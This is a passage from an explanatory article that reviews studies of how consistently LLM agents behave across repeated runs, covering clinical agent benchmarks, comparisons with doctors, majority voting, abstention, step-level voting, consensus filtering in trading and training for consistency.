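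Across runs of one task at the higher temperature, Llama recorded the same blood pressure as 118/77 under the systolic code, 118 under the diastolic code, and 77 under the diastolic code. In a second task, it ordered a gram of magnesium in one run and filed a test result in another. Some orders also went to the wrong address on the record server. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same referral to both addresses, the server created it at one and rejected it at the other. MedAgentBench never carries out orders and returns a success message for any order the software can parse, so nothing prompted the agent to retry.

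The benchmark's pass or fail mark often did not reflect these differences. For 22 of Llama's 43 tasks at the higher temperature, the orders varied but the mark did not. Agents failed nearly all such tasks in every run, but in different ways. No agent passed a task in all five runs while changing what it ordered. The study shows that weak agents fail inconsistently, but does not establish whether a capable agent would succeed while ordering different tests or doses. The later version of MedAgentBench gives agents simpler tools, which might prevent many of the misdirected orders.

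*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger agents a harder test, but its scores measure only success. Its 100 tasks are adapted from real consultations between family doctors and specialists. An agent has to search the record, reach a judgement, place orders and write a note, which takes 27 tool calls on average. The record server carries out the orders, and every run starts from a fresh copy. Twelve models attempted each task three times.

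GPT-5.5 did best, with an average success rate of 46.3 percent, a pass@3 of 57.4 percent and a pass^3 of 28 percent. The pass@3 figure cannot be a direct count, because three runs of 100 tasks would give a whole-number percentage. It matches the shortcut formula that underestimates pass@3, and with that formula, the results by task can be recovered from the published scores.

| Tasks out of 100 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
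|---|---|---|
| Solved in all three runs | 28 | 18 |
| Mixed results | 34 | 29 |
| Failed in all three runs | 38 | 53 |

GPT-5.5 therefore solved 62 tasks at least once, and 29 percent of its failed runs were on tasks it solved in another run. A mixed result does not always mean the patient would have received different care. Each task has about seven checks and the agent must pass all of them, so leaving one item out of a note can turn a success into a failure. A language model also grades some of the checks, which may add variation. However, a common failure in placing orders was to write the correct action in the note but never create the order, which would matter a good deal to a patient waiting for a scan.

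Across five runs of *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), a system that searches patient records for evidence, no average score varied by more than a point. But two runs received the same score on an individual question only 80 to 92 percent of the time, depending on the test and set-up.

### Are doctors more consistent?

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared models and doctors on 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will or discharge them. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times at a temperature of 1. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 82 percent of the dilemmas. Twenty-five US physicians answered each dilemma once, and agreement among them was low, with a kappa of 0.24. On 24 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70 percent of the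 physicians chose the same option.

The study compares each model with itself but the doctors with one another, so it doesn't show that models are more consistent than doctors. A doctor who always puts the patient's wishes first could give the same 50 answers every year and still disagree with half of the panel. Different models also disagree with one another. In the study of medical ethics cases, kappa was between 0.80 and 1.00 for repeated runs of the same model but 0.55 between the five models. The six models in the study by Landon and colleagues split three to three on two of the four hospital cases.

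None of these studies gave the same doctor the same case twice, as a fair comparison with a chatbot would require. The second attempt would have to come weeks later, with the case hidden among others, because a doctor, unlike a chatbot in a new session, may remember the first answer. The doctor and the chatbot would need the same information and the same set of possible answers. Tiredness and anything learned in between would also affect the doctor's two attempts, but not repeated runs of an unchanged model.

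Some of the studies report very high human agreement, but on an easier task. In the triage study, the two urologists classified the chatbots' advice and agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.99). Recognising that a chatbot has advised a patient to go to the emergency department is much simpler than deciding whether the patient should go. The cancer study compares accuracy instead. The hospital's tumour board (a meeting of specialists who agree on a treatment) followed the German guidelines in 21 of 30 cases, the same number as ChatGPT's majority answer. The board met once per patient, so nobody knows whether it would have decided the same way again.

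Disagreement between doctors is also useful because a patient who asks a second doctor may hear a different view of a hard choice. Asking the same model again will usually produce the same view, both for that patient and for everyone else who uses it. Chandak and colleagues warn that one widely used model would spread its own priorities in this way. They also found no sign that models varied more on the dilemmas that divided the doctors, so repeating the question would not show a patient which choices are contested.

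### What written cases leave out

A written case limits what the model knows about the patient. A doctor who is unsure about a discharge can examine the patient, ask who is at home, or wait for the next blood test. Landon and colleagues found that models given a short case often did not ask for more information. The records in the cancer study may have left out how fit a patient was, or what treatment was feasible. Fuller information might make answers more consistent in some cases, but it might also add facts that affect the answer differently from run to run.

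In a hospital, a clinician normally reviews a model's advice before it can affect a patient. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* describes a rare test of this in real care. A tumour board chose a treatment for each of 17 patients, then read recommendations from two small models. The first-choice treatment matched the board's in only 35 percent of cases for one model and 41 percent for the other. But the advice led to a substantial improvement in just one case, by pointing out a follow-up examination that nobody had done. If the models had given different advice on another run, most patients' care would probably have stayed the same.

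That protection depended on the board deciding before it saw the advice. A tired doctor who reads the advice first may rely on it more. The doctor also sees only one run, so can't tell whether another run would have reversed the recommendation. Review works best on visible errors. A pharmacist would probably question a dose 11 times too high, but a reviewer is less likely to catch a referral that an agent never placed, because there is nothing on the screen to check. Many people also ask a chatbot about their symptoms at home, so the patient reads the advice before any clinician does.

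## Voting and abstaining across repeated runs

A customer or patient usually gets the result of a single run. The company could instead run the agent several times and return the most common answer, a method researchers call self-consistency. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed it in 2022 for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites their finding that a vote among 40 answers to each problem raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on grade-school maths from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Wang's group wanted to improve accuracy, but voting also changes how often an agent contradicts itself, and accuracy and consistency do not always improve together.

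### What a vote does to a yes-or-no choice

Suppose an agent gives the more common of two answers with probability p. Two single runs then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A three-run vote returns the common answer if at least two of the runs give it, so:

P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If a single run gives a particular answer with probability p, let P be the probability that a majority of three runs gives it. P is 0.972 when p is 0.9, but only 0.648 when p is 0.6. Two separate three-run votes disagree with probability 2P(1 − P).

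| Runs in each vote | Two votes disagree, p = 0.9 | Two votes disagree, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 48% |
| 3 | 5% | 46% |
| 5 | 2% | 43% |
| 15 | under 0.01% | 34% |

Voting takes few runs to give consistent results in clear cases, but many more in close ones. At p = 0.6, each vote would need about 90 runs for two votes to disagree as rarely as three-run votes do at p = 0.9.

The formula does not depend on which answer is right. If the refund agent wrongly refuses a valid claim 60 percent of the time, a single run gets it right 40 percent of the time, a five-run vote 32 percent and a fifteen-run vote 21 percent. The agent contradicts itself less and makes more mistakes. (Deterministic serving has a similar drawback, and the answer it repeats need not even be the agent's most common one.)

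With more than two possible answers, the right one only needs to be the most common to win the vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that an agent that is right 30 percent of the time can still win every vote if its wrong answers are all different. It will lose if the wrong answers cluster on a single value.

### When the most common answer is wrong

The same guide's claim that accuracy rises steadily with the number of answers can hold for an average over many questions, but not for every question. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models answer 198 graduate-level science questions at least 64 times each. Voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2 to 36.9 percent and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3 to 31.3 percent, but it lowered accuracy on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama. The averages still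 rose because a minority of large gains outweighed many smaller losses. A question that a model gets right 20 percent of the time can lose at most 20 points, while one it gets right 55 percent of the time can gain up to 45.

One remedy is to hold a full vote only when a few initial answers disagree too much. Bahuguna drew eight answers, accepted the most common if at least three-quarters agreed, and otherwise voted over all 64. This rule used about a third fewer answers than always voting over all 64, and its accuracy stayed within 0.2 points. Agreement was still a poor guide, because the models were often wrong when their answers agreed most. In the group of questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5 percent of the time and Llama's 28.6 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing among the four options.

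Both models are small and old. Newer ones usually reason at length, and Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how this affects voting. Althoubi used the open Qwen3 models, which can run with reasoning on or off, and compared each model with itself. In all ten comparisons, covering two model sizes and five benchmarks, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, typically by 13 percentage points. Matching errors are harder for the right answer to outvote. But reasoning also made errors less common, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37 to 14 percent.

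On the main set of maths problems, the two effects roughly cancelled. Voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers the model seemed more confident in, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark reliably beat a plain vote.

### Question-answering agents

These tests scored single answers. Mehta's study of question-answering agents tests whether voting helps when a model has to search before it answers. The current version covers 200 questions from HotpotQA, each requiring facts from two of ten supplied paragraphs. The agent could search for titles, open a paragraph, or give its final answer. Four models attempted every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total.

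| Model | Runs correct | Distinct action sequences in ten runs | Accuracy with one or two sequences | Accuracy with four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% |

Agents' accuracy was 18 to 45 points higher on questions where their runs took similar paths. Much of this gap comes from difficulty, since a hard question can make an agent both take different paths across runs and answer wrongly. Mehta therefore sorted the questions by how often all four models got them right. On the 132 easy questions, the gap shrank to 16.5 points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, and disappeared for Claude.

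On the 36 hard questions, the gap reversed for three of the models, because agents that took the same path each time usually gave an answer that was marked wrong. Some of those answers were actually right, such as "Kelly Osbourne" where the key had "Kelly Lee Osbourne". With more lenient marking, the gap was 9 to 16 points in the expected direction for all four models.

Mehta concludes that consistency and accuracy remain linked after controlling for difficulty, but this holds for only three of the models. With difficulty held constant, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, only −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and zero for Claude. The control may be slightly too strict, because each model's own results went into the measure of difficulty.

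The study's other well-known finding, that runs diverge at the second step, applies to Llama but not to Claude or GPT-5. Llama's runs had diverged by then on 50.5 percent of questions, compared with 4 to 6 percent for the other two. Llama was right on 71.7 percent of the questions where its runs split early and 85.8 percent of the rest, which fits the idea that the first search query determines what the agent reads next.

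Early agreement between runs is a poor warning that the majority answer is wrong. Given one question where an agent's majority answer was right and one where it was wrong, agreement at the second step identified the wrong one 49 to 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Measures based on the completed runs did so 62 to 78 percent of the time. Consistency across completed runs also outperformed the agents' own confidence ratings, scoring 65 to 74 percent against 48 to 55 percent on 100 questions with three models.

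Mehta also drew one run per question for each model, ranked the four models, and repeated this 10,000 times. In 29.3 percent of the repetitions, the ranking differed from the one based on all ten runs. The top two models were only 1.9 points apart and the bottom two 1.5, so most of the errors were probably swaps between adjacent models.

### Voting compared with abstaining

Mehta used the recorded runs to compare two policies. One answers every question by a vote among three runs. The other answers only when all three runs agree, and otherwise abstains and leaves the question for a person.

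| Model | One run | Three-run vote | Accuracy when all three agree | Questions answered | Wrong answers per 100 questions: one run | Wrong answers per 100 questions: all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | 26 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 19 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 20 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 28 | 17 |

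Three-run votes added 0 to 2 points of accuracy. Abstaining added 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but those models left 38 to 46 percent of questions unanswered. Ten-run votes did slightly better than three-run votes, adding 4.4 points for Llama and 2.0 for Claude, but did not help Gemini.

Mehta attributes the weak effect of voting to early wrong actions that commit an agent to a wrong course. That explains why a single run fails to recover, but for a vote to fail, most runs must also make the same mistake, or at least reach the same wrong answer. The difference between models fits this account, since Llama's runs varied the most and it gained the most from voting.

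In the table, voting produces more right answers to the same questions, while abstaining raises accuracy only on the questions the agent still answers. When Llama abstains, its right answers fall from 74 per 100 questions to 47, and someone has to deal with the 46 it leaves open. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to approve agents for use in companies, therefore evaluates the agent together with the people who review its cases, on reliability, oversight and cost.

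In Mehta's data, a vote would have been right about 62 percent of the time on the questions where Llama's three runs did not all agree, so reviewers would have to be right more often than that on those questions to raise overall accuracy. For the other three models, they would have to exceed between 70 and 73 percent. Gemini's threshold is 70 percent, and its unanimous answers were right only 73 percent of the time, so agreement between its runs revealed almost nothing about whether an answer was right.

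Abstaining also leaves some inconsistency in how an agent treats like cases. Suppose an agent approves a borderline refund claim in 60 percent of runs and abstains unless three runs agree, which happens only 28 percent of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). Two customers with that same claim would get opposite automatic decisions in about 3 percent of cases, down from 48 percent with single runs. In 40 percent of cases, however, one would get an automatic decision while the other waited for a member of staff. Mehta also warns that an agent may abstain more often on rare kinds of question or on requests in minority languages, which would not be visible in an overall accuracy figure.

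A company could instead let the agent decide when to ask for help. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models differ widely in how sure they must be before they act, and that neither a model's size nor its family predicts this threshold. The thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini were 38 percentage points apart. If the company uses an outside rule based on repeated runs, it can at least choose the threshold.

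### Consistently wrong tasks

If an agent always gives the same wrong answer on a task, requiring more matching runs will not filter that answer out. Requiring five matching runs instead of three raised GPT-5's accuracy from 88.1 to 90.2 percent and Claude's only from 87.8 to 88.4 percent, and both answered fewer questions.

Mehta counts a task as consistently wrong if its ten runs took at most two different paths and the majority answer was wrong. Between 5.5 and 10 percent of tasks met this definition, depending on the model, and Mehta treats that share as the limit on what filtering can achieve. These tasks accounted for 61 percent of errors by Claude, the more consistent agent, but 25 percent of Llama's, so a larger share of Claude's errors could not be detected by repeating the task.

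The count misses some of the problem because runs can reach the same wrong answer by different paths. Gemini had 9 percent of its questions in this category, yet about 17 percent produced three matching wrong answers. Mehta attributes Gemini's poor result to its consistently wrong tasks, but by this count Claude had slightly more of them. A filter that compares answers can't detect an error when all the answers match, so the share of questions with matching wrong answers limits how many errors it can catch.

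Three matching runs are also weak evidence that an agent is consistent at all. Mehta gives a formula for how far the observed agreement can be from the true probability of the most common answer, with 95 percent confidence:

margin = √(ln(2 / 0.05) / 2k)

The margin is 0.78 for three runs, 0.43 for ten and 0.30 for twenty. If all three runs agree, the true probability of that answer could be anything above 0.22, and Mehta acknowledges that the bound is uninformative at this size. The formula is cautious, but three runs are too few even with an exact calculation, because an answer that an agent gives only 37 percent of the time will still come up three times in a row in one case out of 20. The evidence for the filter is its measured accuracy on these 200 questions, and a company would have to measure that again on its own tasks.

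Larger models may not remove these errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers and the model's temperature-zero answer all have the same wrong meaning. On science questions, self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, while other errors became much rarer. As one would expect, a detector that measures how much the answers vary did no better than guessing at finding self-consistent errors.

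A different model may catch some self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues improved detection by training a detector on a second model's internal activations as it read the first model's answer. These models date from 2024, and models from different companies can share a bias. Three such models nearly always agreed on "buy" for the same stocks.

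### Votes on whole runs and on single steps

An agent can vote after several complete runs or before each action. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested the first approach on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Four runs were about 50% more likely than one to include a correct run. Majority voting and two other ways of choosing a run produced much smaller gains, and in some cases the choice got worse as the number of runs grew.

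The chance that at least one run succeeds is a hard standard, because reaching it requires already knowing the answer. GPT-5 was generally worse at recognising another model's correct runs than that model was itself. The researchers suggest that models judge familiar work better. However, they scored these judgements only on correct runs, so a model that approved all its own runs would get a perfect score.

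Voting on each action should improve consistency more, because it can stop a difference before it changes what the agent sees next. In the earlier example, two 20-step runs that match at each step with probability 0.95 stay identical throughout 36 percent of the time. A three-way vote before every action would raise that to 93 percent. But if the variation comes from two open choices, each with a 0.6 chance of matching, voting raises the figure only from 36 to 48 percent.

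More consistent actions are not necessarily better. In *Don't Overthink It* (Sethi, 2026), an agent had to find objects in a simulated house and put them in the right place. It completed 36.7 percent of the tasks whether it generated one action per step at temperature zero or voted over four or eight proposals. The model had only 3 billion parameters and probably could not plan the harder tasks however often it tried. Sethi did not measure whether voting made repeated runs more alike.

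*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), shows what step-by-step voting can do under the right conditions. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, a separate call gave the model a fixed procedure to follow, the previous move and the current position, and the software kept asking until one move was k votes ahead of every other. If the right move has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability:

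p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Without voting, a model that is right 99 percent of the time at each step has about a 37 percent chance of completing even 100 steps without an error. If the winning answer at each step must lead by three votes, the model's chance of completing all the moves without an error is about 34 percent, and if it must lead by four, the chance is about 99 percent. The system also discarded badly formatted replies, on the assumption that a model that gets the format wrong has often made other mistakes too. It completed the puzzle without an error.

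The method requires someone to divide the task into small steps in advance, and the model's most likely answer must be right at every step. A single position where the most likely move is wrong would be enough to make the method fail, and more votes would make that failure more certain. Tasks such as reading an airline's policy or diagnosing a software bug can rarely be divided into such steps.

### Selective consensus in trading

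A trading system can also apply agreement to the evidence and leave the decision to one agent. Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTTRADE*, start from the observation that trading agents tend to treat everything they retrieve as equally reliable. In their system, TrustTrade, several different models each write reports on a company's finances, market data, news and public sentiment. The software splits the reports into single claims, compares the claims' meanings and any figures they contain, and groups those that are similar enough. Each group gets a score:

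score = α × share of reports that support the claim + (1 − α) × average similarity within the group

The setting α determines how much each part counts. Suppose two of three reports state that revenue rose by about 12 percent, and their wordings have a similarity of 0.9. With α at 0.5, the claim scores 0.78. The system keeps high-scoring claims and gives less weight to the rest. A trading agent then decides what to buy or sell. TrustTrade also gives that agent price trends calculated by ordinary code and a record of the results of its earlier trades.

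The researchers compared TrustTrade with single-model traders, buying and holding, and several standard trading rules, using Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in the first quarter of 2024 and from 1 January to 18 February 2026. For the earlier period, they also recruited 19 people at Harvard to trade in a simulation. Filtering the reports by consensus raised the average return in 2024 from about 10 to 26 percent, and the maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, from about 3 to 8 percent. Buying and holding also had a high return and a large drawdown, so part of the gain may come from holding more stock.

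TrustTrade does not report repeated runs of the same system on the same days, although its title refers to reducing "decision uncertainty". Li and colleagues measure stability by how often the agent's decision at each stage of its analysis matched its final decision within one run. That agreement improved, but an agent could stick to its first view in every run and still start with a different view each time. It is therefore unknown whether selective consensus narrows the spread between runs. It may, because averaging several reports should make the trading agent's input steadier. But if every model reads the same false news story, the false claim will get a high score. The researchers also note that the filter can discard a correct claim that only one report contains.

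### Training for consistency

Voting takes extra computation on every request, while training an agent to behave more consistently takes a lot of computation once and no extra afterward. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* trains an agent this way by rewarding consistency between its runs. A language model compares the actions of two runs at each turn and scores them 0 if they mean the same, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. A small network learns to predict the total of these scores over the rest of the run, with later turns counting for less. During training, the agent receives a higher reward when that predicted total is lower.

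The researchers trained small Qwen models and tested them on two benchmarks of tool use and customer service, with eight runs of each of eight tasks in the main tests. They measured variation as the standard deviation of the agent's progress divided by its average progress. Variation fell by up to half in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, and average progress rose in all eight.

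Dividing the standard deviation by average progress makes some of these results look better than they are, because the ratio falls when progress rises even if the standard deviation stays the same. For the 3-billion-parameter model on the customer service tasks, the ratio fell by 31 percent, but multiplying the published averages back together suggests that the standard deviation fell by only about 6 percent. A direct comparison of the 7-billion-parameter model's actions across runs found that disagreement fell by 53 percent on the tool-use tasks and did not change on the customer service tasks.

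A reward for agreement alone does not distinguish consistent success from consistent failure. On one customer service task, training lowered the agent's average progress from 0.375 to 0.125 as its results became less varied. The researchers think starting from a reasonably capable agent kept this from happening more often. When they added a reward for progress, both consistency and progress got worse, perhaps because most of the progress came in the last few turns and earlier turns received almost no reward.

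### Cost, comparison and side effects

Three runs cost three times as much as one. For Mehta's short searches, that came to between 3 and 15 cents per question, but a coding agent may take dozens of steps per run. A company can reduce the cost by stopping early. In a three-run vote on a yes-or-no question, the third run matters only if the first two disagree, so a company can get the same result with an average of 2.2 runs when p is 0.9 and 2.5 when p is 0.6.

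Sethi's system applies this idea to single actions. It samples two proposals, acts at once if they match, and otherwise samples more, up to a limit. In the simulated house it needed 16 model calls per task, compared with 47 for an eight-way vote. Stopping after two proposals risks picking the action the agent proposes less often. If the agent proposes one of two actions 60 percent of the time, about three in ten matching pairs will be for the other action.

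To hold a vote, the software must also recognise when two results are the same. This is easy for a number or a multiple-choice letter. Sethi's software ignores capitals, punctuation and extra spaces when it compares short actions. For free text, *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a variant called universal self-consistency, in which a language model judges which answers agree. *D-Mem* (2026), a memory system for agents, prompts a language model to check whether at least two of three answers share a meaning and to copy one of them word for word. The prompt gives "Jan 2023" and "January 2023" as an example of a match.

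A language model that judges answers from repeated runs can be much more accurate when it picks one of them than when it writes a new answer based on them. *Sherlock* (2025), a system for checking agents' work, tested both methods using a model specialised in judging. On programming problems, 76.2 percent of results were right when the judge picked an existing answer, compared with 65.2 percent when it wrote a new one. On tasks that involved calling tools, the figures were 71.4 and 39.7 percent. A general-purpose model was better than the specialised judge at rewriting code and tool calls. With either method, the judge is itself a language model and may group the same answers differently on another run.

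Voting separately on each part of a result can produce something that no run proposed. Suppose an airline cancels a flight and three runs suggest what to do for a passenger. One suggests rebooking the passenger and refunding the fare, another suggests rebooking and issuing a voucher, and the third suggests a refund and a voucher. Each action has two votes out of three, so the passenger would get all three. The software should count votes for whole proposals, including the amounts of any refund or voucher.

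The vote also has to come before the action. If three runs each pay a $120 refund before the software compares them, the customer receives $360. For coding tasks, a developer can give each run its own copy of the project and apply only the chosen patch. A refund desk would need a copy of its booking and payment systems for each run. Without those copies, the runs can still look up orders and read policies separately, but each must stop at the first action that changes anything and submit it as a proposal. The software then counts the proposals, checks that the order has not changed, and makes one payment.
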